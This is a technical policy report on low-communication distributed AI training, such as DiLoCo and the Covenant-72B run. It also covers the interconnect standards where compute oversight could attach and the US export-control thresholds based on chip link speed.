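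Part of DiLoCo's advantage comes from its outer optimizer and does not depend on having several replicas. A single replica with the outer optimizer also beat ordinary training at every model size tested. Two replicas did slightly worse than one at sizes up to 4 billion parameters and as well as one at 10 billion.

The loss also rose as the replicas synchronised less often, up to the longest interval tested, 300 steps. The increase was smaller for larger models.

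### Covenant-72B

The largest published test over the public internet among these works is Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens and, in *Covenant-72B*, describe the run as the largest of its kind. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

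Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators could take part. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. Because the organisers did not know or trust them all, validation software tested whether each update improved the model, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful work.

Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged a compressed update with the others. To compress an update, the software divides it into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block. It sends two bits for the value of each change and 12 bits for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number. The software stores most of what it leaves out and adds it to the next update, so small changes that persist are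 eventually sent.

The exchange took 70 seconds per round, so participants spent 94.5% of their time calculating. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, each exchange took 8.3 minutes and participants spent about 82% of their time calculating, even though they synchronised only every 100 steps.

Lidin and colleagues assume that no participant exceeded 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but at those speeds the transfers would not fit in the 70 seconds. One update is about 2 GB by the arithmetic above, so uploading it at 110 Mb/s would take about 145 seconds. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. Either the real connections were faster or some of the transfer happened outside the time counted. Either way, average traffic over a whole round was low, with each participant uploading about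 1.6 MB/s and downloading about 30 MB/s. The upload rate is close to the inference pod's 1.44 MB/s, but the download rate is much higher.

Covenant-72B also shows that performance and standards are separate questions. Participants uploaded their updates to a commercial cloud storage service and downloaded everyone else's, so their machines did not need the same interconnect standard or a direct connection to each other. Participants still needed fast links inside their own machines.

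The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two conventionally trained models of similar size, K2 and Llama 2 70B, scored 65.5% and 65.6%. But Covenant-72B had reached only 62.5% before a short final phase of training on higher-quality text, and it did worse than both other models on some other tests. The three models were also trained on different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison can't isolate how much the slow links reduced quality. It does show that a decentralised run can produce a model that is respectable by the standards of an older generation.

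The table compares the run with others. The first three figures are calculated with the six-operations rule. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the rest. Its figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 come from the developers, and those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Model | Operations in training | Compared with Covenant-72B |
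|---|---|---|
| Largest DiLoCo model of Charles and colleagues | 1.2 × 10²² | 1/40 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 1/8 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 79 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 138 times |

### The costs of working apart

When replicas continue training during an exchange, the average they receive is stale, meaning it is based on weights they have since changed. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. They still recommend at most five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

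*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the method more fragile. It reimplemented only the overlapping part of Streaming DiLoCo, without the fragments, and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a five-step delay. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original paper's settings. The paper suggests that fragments are crucial for stability because they leave only part of the model out of date at any time.

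Decoupled DiLoCo has a similar weakness. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on a mixture of older and newer chips. When the central program updated the model as soon as one learner sent its results, no chip was idle, but the average score in image tests was 25.7%. Waiting for all eight learners raised the score to 37.6%, but the chips then did useful work only 84% of the time. A short grace period for slower learners gave 37.0% without idle time.

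Drift is a separate problem that limits how many replicas can usefully take part. Replicas that train on different text move towards different solutions, and averaging several good models may not produce a good one. In Charles and colleagues' results, the penalty grows with every doubling of the number of replicas. Douillard and colleagues say the most urgent subject for further work is how to use more replicas efficiently. Covenant-72B trained with about 17 replicas at a time, but no equivalent model was trained conventionally for comparison, so nobody knows how much using that many replicas reduced its quality.

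If quality limits a run to about eight replicas, the sites have to be large. A run on 100,000 H100s would need 12,500 at each of eight sites. Patel and Nishball estimate that the full cluster would draw 150 megawatts, so each site would draw about 19 megawatts. Such a site would be easier to power than the full cluster but still hard to overlook.

Memory sets another lower limit on the size of a site. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, unless the developer also splits the model between sites and sends activations over the slow links. In ordinary 32-bit training, the weights and optimizer state take up 12 bytes per parameter. DiLoCo adds a copy of the last shared weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, which brings the total to 20 bytes. A 671-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 13.4 TB at each site, before counting activations.

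Streaming DiLoCo reduces this overhead because the chips need the extra data for only one fragment at a time, and the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory. Douillard and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 100 billion parameters, the extra data adds about 2% to the memory used on the chips. Training still requires the original 12 bytes per parameter, which is about 8 TB for the 671-billion-parameter model, or the combined memory of roughly 100 H100s with 80 GB each.

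### Joining a few huge data centres by fibre

Companies that own several large data centres can also join them with fast links, which reduces their need for DiLoCo. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre, at distances the companies have not made public. Companies do this mainly because few places can supply a single customer with enough electricity for the largest training runs. These runs already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and projections cited in the paper reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

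A whole data centre can act as one participant in gradient synchronisation. Its replicas first add up their gradients over the local network, and the site then exchanges a single set of totals with the other sites. The traffic between sites therefore depends on the size of the model and the length of a step, and hardly at all on the number of chips at each site. For the 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps, a site would send about 2.1 Tb/s, which would take six 400 Gb/s links. A company would want several times that capacity to avoid leaving chips idle, which is still modest for a project of this size. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that unused optical cables in the United States, known as dark fibre, could provide the capacity.

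In an example by Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) of Epoch AI, which Rahman summarises, 4,800 km of fibre connects 23 large data centres that together draw 10 gigawatts. Distance adds little delay, since light travels through that length of fibre in about 24 milliseconds. Sevilla and Troynikov consider such a network technically feasible.

For oversight, this case is almost the opposite of Covenant-72B, because the sites are enormous, a few known companies own them, and nobody could hide their power supply. But a regulator who assessed each site separately would underestimate the size of the run. A cluster threshold would have to specify when several sites count as one cluster. The speed of the fibre between them would be a poor test, because Decoupled DiLoCo can train across sites linked at only a few gigabits per second.

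### What this means for governance

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two situations that policy discussions often confuse. In "distributed training", one organisation coordinates a run across several sites. In "decentralised training", many contributors supply the chips and nobody is in overall control. They expect distributed training to help the leading companies get round limits on electricity and stay ahead. They worry more about decentralised training, because a government that wanted to stop a dangerous run might find no owner to hold responsible and no single place to switch it off. They also see benefits, such as training on private data that never leaves its owner and a counterweight to the largest companies. In 2025 they knew of no fully decentralised training system.

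Kryś and colleagues' other main concern is that a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small job. Less frequent synchronisation makes this more practical. Providers could detect it more easily if they shared information, but Kryś and colleagues think customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly.

They think hardware still matters. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but not how many a developer needs. In their view, export controls are therefore still useful, and a registry or any other measure that tracks the chips themselves would be too. They also suggest that export rules might put more emphasis on the links inside a node and on memory speed, since DiLoCo makes neither less important.

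Ansari is more pessimistic and calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile". If distributed training continues to scale, Ansari writes, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. The experiments support this warning for measures that rely on slow links between sites. They support it less for measures that rely on finding the sites, because every site still has to hold a replica of the model and too many replicas degrade it. Even so, Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds in a simulation that thresholds based on cluster size alone may not suffice.

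Forecasts for frontier models rely on extrapolation. The controlled comparisons go no higher than 10 billion parameters or eight replicas. The bandwidth figures for models with hundreds of billions of parameters come from simulations, which cover the time spent waiting but not the quality of the resulting model. Covenant-72B used less than 1% of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Published experiments have also focused mostly on the first and longest phase of training, although Kryś and colleagues expect later phases, such as reinforcement learning, to suit slow links even better.

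DiLoCo replaces only the exchange of gradients between complete replicas of a model. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can similarly reduce communication in tensor and pipeline parallelism. If so, a site would no longer need enough memory for a whole model, and much smaller groups of chips could join a large run.

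## What interconnect standards specify, and where oversight could attach

Even when replicas at different sites rarely communicate, the chips within each site need fast links to train a replica. Companies build those links to technical standards. Some standards belong to one company and others to an industry group, so who could add an oversight function depends on the network.

### The main families

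NVIDIA designs the ports, switches and rules for NVLink, its scale-up technology. Since 2025 it has licensed NVLink to other chip designers under the name NVLink Fusion. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils NVHBM Memory To Turbocharge AI Chip Speeds By 30%* reports that Amazon has committed to using NVLink Fusion in its Trainium4 accelerator.

Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is the open alternative. Twelve companies lead its consortium, including AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Alibaba. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) reports more than 70 other members.

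InfiniBand and Ethernet mostly serve the scale-out network. An industry association publishes the InfiniBand specification, but NVIDIA is the main supplier of the hardware. Ethernet has many suppliers, and two projects adapt it to AI. Spectrum-X is NVIDIA's combination of Ethernet switches and network cards. Ultra Ethernet is a specification with two versions for AI and one for scientific computing. It comes from a consortium whose founders include AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta and Microsoft, according to Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet*.

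Google designs its own links between TPUs. Huawei does the same for its Ascend accelerators with UnifiedBus, which Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* calls proprietary. Converge Digest reports that Huawei is releasing the version 2.0 specification to industry partners, so other companies can build to a standard that Huawei wrote.

| Family | Who controls it | Role | Bandwidth per chip | Largest group |
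|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 | NVIDIA | Scale-up | 3 TB/s | 72 chips, with 1,152 planned |
| UALink | UALink Consortium | Scale-up | 3.6 TB/s in AMD's Helios rack | 1,024 chips |
| InfiniBand | Industry association, with NVIDIA as main supplier | Scale-out | 0.45 TB/s in NVIDIA's Rubin rack | Depends on the layers of switches |
| Spectrum-X Ethernet | NVIDIA, building on public Ethernet standards | Scale-out | 0.45 TB/s in NVIDIA's Rubin rack | 131,072 network cards with two layers of switches |
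| Ultra Ethernet | Ultra Ethernet Consortium | Scale-out | Depends on the equipment | Depends on the equipment |
| Google's inter-chip links | Google | Scale-up | – | 4,096 chips for TPUv4, 8,960 in a later system |
| UnifiedBus | Huawei | Scale-up, with a scale-out version over Ethernet | About 2 TB/s | 8,192 chips, with 15,488 planned |

The bandwidth figures add both directions together, though Huawei may count differently. *Inside Huawei's plan to make thousands of AI chips think like one* (The Digital Insider, 2025) quotes the company's total of 16 PB/s for an Atlas 950 system, and the Huawei figure is that total divided by the system's 8,192 chips. The AMD figure comes from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. Helios sends UALink traffic over Ethernet equipment.

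The number of chips in a group is a poor measure of its computing power. According to NVIDIA, 72 Rubin accelerators deliver 1,260 petaflops in 8-bit training (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). Huawei claims about 8,000 petaflops for its 8,192 chips. The Huawei system has 114 times as many chips but only about six times the computing power, so a limit on the number of chips in a fast group would restrict Huawei's customers far more than NVIDIA's.

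NVLink 6 is another example of a standard's speed changing while its name stays the same. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA cut NVLink 6's listed bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per chip without announcing it. Hardwareluxx attributes the cut mainly to trouble keeping signals clean at the original frequency.

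### What a standard fixes

An interconnect standard has several layers, each with its own rules. UALink is a useful example because Kalyanasundharam describes all of them.

The physical layer specifies the signals. One UALink lane carries 200 Gb/s, and four lanes carry 800 Gb/s in each direction. Most of this layer comes from Ethernet, so manufacturers can reuse Ethernet cables and connectors. The standard doesn't fix the bandwidth of a whole accelerator, which depends on how many lanes the designer gives it.

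The data link layer groups data into packets of 640 bytes, adds a checksum to each, and resends any packet that arrives damaged. It also lets the two devices on a link exchange short messages, including a request for the other device's identity and port number.

The upper layers define what the data means. One accelerator can read from another's memory, write to it, or change a value there in a single uninterrupted operation. Each accelerator has a ten-bit identifier for directing this traffic. Ten bits allow 1,024 identifiers, which is the maximum number of accelerators in a UALink pod.

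That limit shows how a standard can cap the size of a group in every product that follows it. The limit would be a weak oversight measure, because an operator can join several pods into a larger cluster. UALink does not specify how pods communicate, so the builder chooses the speed and equipment for the links between them.

UALink includes optional encryption. When an operator switches it on, data stays encrypted from one accelerator to another, including inside the switches. This protects against someone attaching a device to a cable to read or alter traffic. It can also protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre, in which case the customer's own protected software environment controls the settings. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin rack also encrypts data in transit on every internal connection,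 including all of NVLink.

Authentication could help oversight by making it harder for an operator to pass off one device as another. Encryption would hinder it by hiding the contents of messages from a network tap, a device that copies traffic for a verifier, unless the verifier also received the keys. The amount and timing of the traffic would probably remain visible, because a switch still has to forward each packet to the right port.

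Manufacturers and operators decide most of what a regulator would want to control. Kalyanasundharam's account of UALink describes no speed cap between pods, no rule on how long an operator must keep records, and no requirement about who may change the firmware (the software built into a device). A government could ask a standards body to add such rules, or impose them directly on manufacturers and operators.

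### Where a control could sit

Oversight would be hardest to avoid at the accelerator's ports, because all of the chip's scale-up traffic goes through them and an owner can't replace them without replacing the chip. A port could record what it is connected to, slow the traffic, or block full-speed communication with chips outside an approved group, as in proposals for fixed sets. UALink's identity messages already provide part of what this would require.

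NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies' accelerators connect to NVLink. NVIDIA supplies a bridge chiplet, a small piece of silicon that translates between the accelerator and NVLink. A control in the bridge would reach accelerators that NVIDIA did not design. But a chip usually has other ways to send data, such as PCIe, the general-purpose connection for devices inside a server, and a control on the NVLink ports alone would miss that traffic.

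Network cards handle traffic bound for the scale-out network. Khashab and colleagues describe cards that track congestion separately for each destination and slow the sender when a destination can't keep up. A similar mechanism with a different rule could cap traffic to other pods, although NVIDIA built this one to keep traffic moving and tested it only for that purpose. Cards are also much easier to replace than accelerators. NVIDIA advertises that NVLink Fusion systems work with any network card and any scale-out switch, so buyers could easily avoid a rule on one supplier's cards by using another's.

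Switches have a practical advantage because there are fewer of them than GPUs. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba connects about 15,000 GPUs with 360 scale-out switches, or one for every 42 GPUs. It estimates that the same GPUs need 7,500 NVLink switches for their scale-up networks, or one for every two GPUs. An inspector could therefore cover the traffic between nodes with far fewer devices than the traffic inside them.

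An operator can already divide the ports of a UALink switch into sets that cannot exchange data, which splits a pod of chips into "virtual pods". Cloud companies can use this to keep customers apart. A regulator could require that the same function keep groups of chips apart permanently, but this would work only if the operator could not change the settings.

Newer switches also do some of the arithmetic of training. With in-network computing, the chips in an all-reduce send their gradients to the switch, which adds them and returns the total. NVIDIA builds this into its NVLink switches, and the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* include it from version 2.0. A switch that performs all-reduces could in principle count them, which would reveal more about the work than a count of bytes. The count would not prove that training was under way, because tensor parallelism uses the same operation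 during inference. In-network computing also conflicts with encryption, because the switch has to read the numbers to add them and so would presumably need the keys.

Inspectors can see a building's cable plant, meaning all its cables and connectors. UALink is for cables shorter than 4 metres and pods of one to four racks, so an inspector could walk round a pod and look for cables that leave it. A Huawei Atlas 950, by contrast, fills 160 cabinets, 32 of them for communication equipment, over about 1,000 square metres, with optical links between the cabinets. Cabling shows only which connections are possible. Spectrum-X networks, for instance, redistribute optical fibres through passive boxes that contain no electronics and so cannot record anything.

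Management software provides the broadest view of a cluster. In a UALink pod, a program called the Pod Controller sets up the devices, manages the virtual pods and collects telemetry (automatic measurements of things such as traffic and errors). The switch maker Astera Labs (2026) offers real-time telemetry and can update its switches' firmware while they run. An auditor could use such software to learn which devices a cluster contains and how the operator has grouped them.

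But the operator runs the management software and could falsify its reports. The company that makes a switch does not always control its software. Upscale AI (2026) plans to sell switches that combine NVIDIA's silicon with Upscale's own version of SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches. A verifier would therefore want attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a device about its identity, software or configuration. Kalyanasundharam's diagram of a possible UALink pod shows a security chip that could sign such statements next to every switch. The signature would confirm which software was running, but someone would still have to examine that software to decide whether its reports were reliable.

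### How the layout changes the task

Spectrum-X uses a multiplane network, which makes clusters larger without adding layers of switches. Consider a network with two layers, in which every lower switch connects to every upper one. If each switch has R ports, a lower switch uses half of them for network cards and half for upper switches. Each upper switch can reach R lower switches, so the network has room for

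**R × R/2 = R²/2 network cards**

A switch with a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s has 128 ports at 800 Gb/s, and a two-tier network of these switches can connect up to 8,192 cards. If each 800 Gb/s card splits its bandwidth into four 200 Gb/s connections, the same switch has 512 ports, and the limit rises to 131,072 cards. Each of a card's four connections goes to a different network, called a plane, and the planes have no links to one another.

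A two-layer multiplane network removes a boundary that oversight might have used. The conventional cluster that Patel and Nishball described had slower links between its islands of 24,576 chips. A two-layer multiplane network can be five times the size of one of those islands and offer full bandwidth throughout, so it would have a slower boundary inside it only if a regulator required one.

Monitoring also becomes harder, because each card spreads its packets across all four planes. A monitor on one plane would capture roughly a quarter of the traffic and could not reconstruct whole messages. A measurement of one link would show 200 Gb/s, although the card can send 800. To capture all the traffic in a network of the maximum size, a verifier would need meters on 512 lower switches in each plane, or 2,048 in total. That is a lot of equipment, but only one meter for every 64 cards.

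Such a network also works well when links fail. Khashab and colleagues found that latency (the delay before data arrives) rose by only 7% when 10% of the links between switches failed, and that traffic recovered from a sudden failure within 3 milliseconds. An authority that disabled a small share of the links would therefore barely slow a training run.

Many clusters use a "rail-optimised" layout, which can obscure which GPU sent a piece of data. The first GPU in every node connects to one switch, the second GPU to another, and so on. If GPU 1 in one node has data for GPU 8 in another, it can pass the data over NVLink to GPU 8 in its own node, which then sends it to GPU 8 in the other node. GPU 8 therefore appears as the sender at the scale-out switch. The total traffic between nodes is unchanged, but a log meant to show what each chip was doing would be misleading.

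Google's TPUv4 clusters use optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre into another without reading the data. These switches can't count packets or recognise their contents, but their settings show exactly which parts of the cluster are connected. Feng and colleagues explain that TPUv4 chips form cubes, and that operators set the switches at the start of a large job to join cubes into the shape it needs. A complete record of the connections could therefore be as short as one list per job, which an auditor could compare with what the operator had declared.

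An optical switch could also enforce a separation more firmly than a packet switch, since no light passes between fibres it has not joined. Each cube takes up two ports on a 128-port switch, so the limit is 64 cubes of 64 chips each, or 4,096 chips. RailX, the design that Feng and colleagues propose, would use separate switches for the rows and columns of a grid and connect 102,400 chips with a single layer of switches of the same size. The weakness of optical switching is that the operator can change the connections, and Feng and colleagues also consider changing them within each training step. An inspection on one day would then reveal little about how the chips were connected on the next, so oversight would need a continuous log of the connections.

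A scale-up group can also have slower links inside it, as UnifiedBus shows. Huawei (2025) presented a design with 64 accelerators in each of 128 racks and one layer of 128 switches between the racks. The designers chose to provide less bandwidth at each step outwards because chips exchange more data with close neighbours. If each switch carries about 100 Tb/s, as the slides indicate, the 128 switches together carry about 1.6 PB/s, a tenth of the total that Huawei quotes for the Atlas 950. The two figures may not describe the same product, but they suggest that a verifier could treat the rack as a natural boundary even within an 8,192-chip "single computer".

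### One company or many

A proprietary standard gives a government one company to deal with. NVIDIA makes the NVLink ports and switches, so a single order could in principle put the same control into every new NVLink system. NVLink Fusion would extend that order's reach because it lets other companies connect their own chips through NVLink. According to Hardwareluxx's *Rebellions und SK Telecom binden eigene NPUs im Rack an*, NVIDIA remains part of every Fusion system through its own processors, accelerators or NVLink equipment. The South Korean company Rebellions, for example, plans to connect its R200 accelerators through NVLink in systems due in 2028.

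The same concentration makes the control hard to check, because outsiders would depend on NVIDIA to say what it had built and whether it worked. One flaw could also affect every cluster at once. Other governments might refuse to trust a mechanism that an American company could change at the US government's request.

An open standard lets independent experts examine the authentication rules for weaknesses. It could also make audits more uniform. O'Gara and colleagues doubted that regulators could adapt every supplier's management software, and UALink's new management specification addresses part of that problem. It defines central control of the system and uses existing protocols such as Redfish, a common format for managing servers. If suppliers follow it, an auditor could use one tool to collect telemetry from several companies' equipment.

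Each supplier would still write its own firmware, so an auditor would have to check every version. UALink also makes its encryption optional, so two compliant products can differ in security. A compulsory oversight feature would need the support of the UALink consortium, whose leading members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. The feature would restrict or monitor these companies' own clusters, so they would have little reason to support it unless a law or an agreement applied to their competitors too.

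An open standard does not guarantee many suppliers. ServerNews' *Интерконнект UALink дорос до версии 2.0* reported that the first UALink chips would go on sale only in 2027. The chip company Marvell has since abandoned its native UALink switches because its main customers chose Ethernet. Tom's Hardware's *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (2026) predicts that Astera Labs will be the only prominent independent company making them. With one supplier, UALink switches would be nearly as concentrated as NVLink, even though the UALink specification is public.

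These arguments for and against each kind of standard are inferences from specifications and product descriptions, not from experiments in which someone built an oversight function into NVLink or UALink and an operator tried to defeat it. The documents make reasonably clear where such a function could go, but not how much it would cost or how long it would keep working if the owner were determined to disable it.

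### Whether buyers could switch

If oversight made one standard slower, costlier or more intrusive, buyers would consider the alternatives. Switching is easy for the scale-out network. NVIDIA sells its Rubin rack with either InfiniBand or Ethernet and lists the same networking bandwidth for both.

Changing the scale-up network is harder, because the accelerator's ports determine which links it can use. The owner of a Rubin rack can't convert it to UALink. A company that designs its own accelerators can choose a different network for each generation. Amazon used its own network for Trainium2 and has chosen NVLink for Trainium4, and it also helps to lead the UALink consortium. Cost already gives buyers a reason to consider alternatives. Feng and colleagues estimate that the scale-up network accounts for about 30% of the price of a GB200 rack.

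AMD's UALink-over-Ethernet system has a higher listed bandwidth than NVLink 6, so a buyer would not obviously lose performance by leaving NVIDIA's standard. PCIe is a weaker substitute for NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Astera Labs showcases 320-lane PCIe 6.0 switch for vendor-agnostic scaling* (2026) describes a switch that connects up to 80 accelerators and carries 20 Tb/s in total. With 80 accelerators, each would get about 31 GB/s in each direction, nearly fifty times less than NVLink 6 and somewhat less than the network card of an H100. That might be enough for running models, but it would badly slow tensor parallelism in training.

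Marvell's decision shows how quickly the industry can change direction. UALink version 1.0 appeared in April 2025. That October, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, started a rival effort called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). Its supporters included NVIDIA and three companies that had backed UALink: AMD, Meta and Microsoft. ESUN lets each company choose how its accelerators read and write each other's memory. By late 2026, Marvell saw no market left for dedicated UALink switches. A rule written around UALink in 2025 would have applied to very little equipment a year and a half later.

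If Ethernet becomes common in scale-up networks, it will be even harder to tell from the standard what a link is for. Marvell plans to base its scale-up products on the design of its existing Ethernet switch. The same type of switch could join the chips in one rack, connect thousands of racks, or carry traffic that has nothing to do with AI. To tell which, a regulator would have to look at how the operator had connected and configured it.

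### Chinese members and Chinese standards

Alibaba sits on the board of the UALink consortium beside American companies, so a Chinese company helps write the standard and knows it as well as its competitors do. The American government could not keep knowledge of the standard from China, although it could still restrict sales of the equipment. A proposal to add monitoring to UALink would need Alibaba's support or have to pass despite its objections. But if the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, both might more easily accept a standard that companies from both countries had written. Alibaba's membership is not evidence that the consortium has discussed oversight.

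Huawei's UnifiedBus limits what any control in an American standard could achieve, because Huawei can use it to build groups of 8,192 accelerators without NVLink or UALink. Huawei has announced a cluster that would join 64 such groups, for a total of more than 520,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* reports that this cluster can use either a widely adopted form of Ethernet or Huawei's own protocol over Ethernet. A control that NVIDIA built into its ports would not affect any of this equipment.

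China could build its own control into UnifiedBus, where Huawei has the same central position that NVIDIA has in NVLink. But each government would then have to trust a mechanism designed by the other side's leading supplier. European regulators could face the same problem, since Huawei is also bringing the Atlas 950 to Europe and the data centres they oversee could contain both interconnects. A limit defined by bandwidth and computing power could apply to both, but a verifier would need some equipment of its own to check compliance without relying on either manufacturer.

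## Link speed as a legal threshold

From October 2022 until late 2023, the United States used a legal limit that combined bandwidth with computing power to decide which AI chips companies could sell to China without a licence. NVIDIA responded by selling chips with slower links, and DeepSeek later trained a leading model on them. US officials also used link speed to define which computing clusters a company had to report.

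### The 600 GB/s rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. The chip limit came in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which added an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090. Officials would normally refuse a licence to send such chips to China.

A chip came under this entry only if it met both a bandwidth threshold and a performance threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s, summed over all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to ordinary memory chips.

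The performance threshold was a score of 4,800. Exporters calculated a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

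The bandwidth test counted traffic over NVLink, PCIe and any other connection equally. It applied to the chip's ports, not to the network. When asked about routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had not meant the chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment. A separate provision could still require a licence for such equipment if the seller knew it was for a Chinese supercomputer.

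The 2022 rule also had a lower tier, which covered any chip that passed either of two thresholds. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* gives these as 8 trillion operations per second and 150 GB/s. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid this tier by slowing the links alone, but the tier mainly restricted sales to countries such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The more important restriction, which applied to China, covered only chips that passed both of its thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them.

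A speed threshold can become outdated. Another entry in the same control list covers equipment for connecting computers externally at more than 80 megabytes per second, and a single network card in an H100 server is about 600 times faster than that.

### The A800 and H800

NVIDIA kept the computing power its Chinese customers wanted and reduced the bandwidth. The A100 has 12 NVLink connections, each carrying 50 GB/s in both directions combined, and the A800 that NVIDIA made for China has only eight. PCIe adds another 64 GB/s to each chip, bringing the total to 664 GB/s for the A100, above the limit, and 464 GB/s for the A800, below it.

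The H800 was the corresponding version of the H100. NVIDIA reduced its NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, making the total about 528 GB/s including PCIe. The H800 was as fast as the H100 in the calculations used for AI. NVIDIA cut its speed in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training language models.

The table applies both versions of the export rule to six NVIDIA chips, including some that did not exist in 2022. The scores are calculated from NVIDIA's published specifications, and the density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

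| Chip | NVLink, both directions | Performance score | Density | Above the 2022 limits | Above the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,800 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 900 GB/s | 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

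The A800 and H800 complied with the limit as written. They show that a manufacturer can redesign a product around a numerical limit within months, and will choose the change that affects its customers least. The limit did force NVIDIA to sell chips with slower links, but the Commerce Department soon decided that those links had not made training hard enough.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped link speed

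In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that "interconnect bandwidth" would no longer be a criterion for restricting chips. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave a more specific reason in the rule itself. It said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones, but it gave no performance figures for particular chips.

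The revised entry uses two measures:

**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

**performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

| Treatment of data-centre chips sold to China | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
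| Sale possible after notifying the bureau | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Sale possible after notifying the bureau | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

In the last two cases, officials have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence.

The density test covers small, efficient chips. A chip that scores 2,000 and measures 300 square millimetres is well below the main threshold of 4,800 for total performance, but it needs a licence because its density is 6.7. Without this test, a customer could buy three of these chips and have more computing power than one chip at the main threshold. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) also describes the new test as a way to stop customers buying many smaller chips in place of a restricted one.

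The limits on link speed and performance density both address the concern that buyers will combine many chips. The 2022 rule allowed a powerful chip if its links were slow enough to make combining it with others less useful. The 2023 rule is based on the assumption that buyers will find a way to combine chips, so it restricts even small chips if their performance per unit of area is high enough.

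The A800 and H800 were already above the performance threshold of 4,800 and had been exempt only because of their slower links, so removing the bandwidth test was enough to restrict them. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that officials instead credited the density threshold with capturing both chips.

In one reply to a comment in the rule, the bureau wrote that it "retains" the parameter for transfer rate. But the thresholds it describes later in the same document do not include that parameter, which agrees with the press release.

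Removing the link-speed threshold made the rule harder to evade but less selective. A chip with very slow links might be useful for inference but nearly useless for a large training run. The new rule still treats it the same as a chip with fast links if their performance scores match. The bureau recognised this and asked companies to propose hardware that could restrict communication securely enough to justify an exemption.

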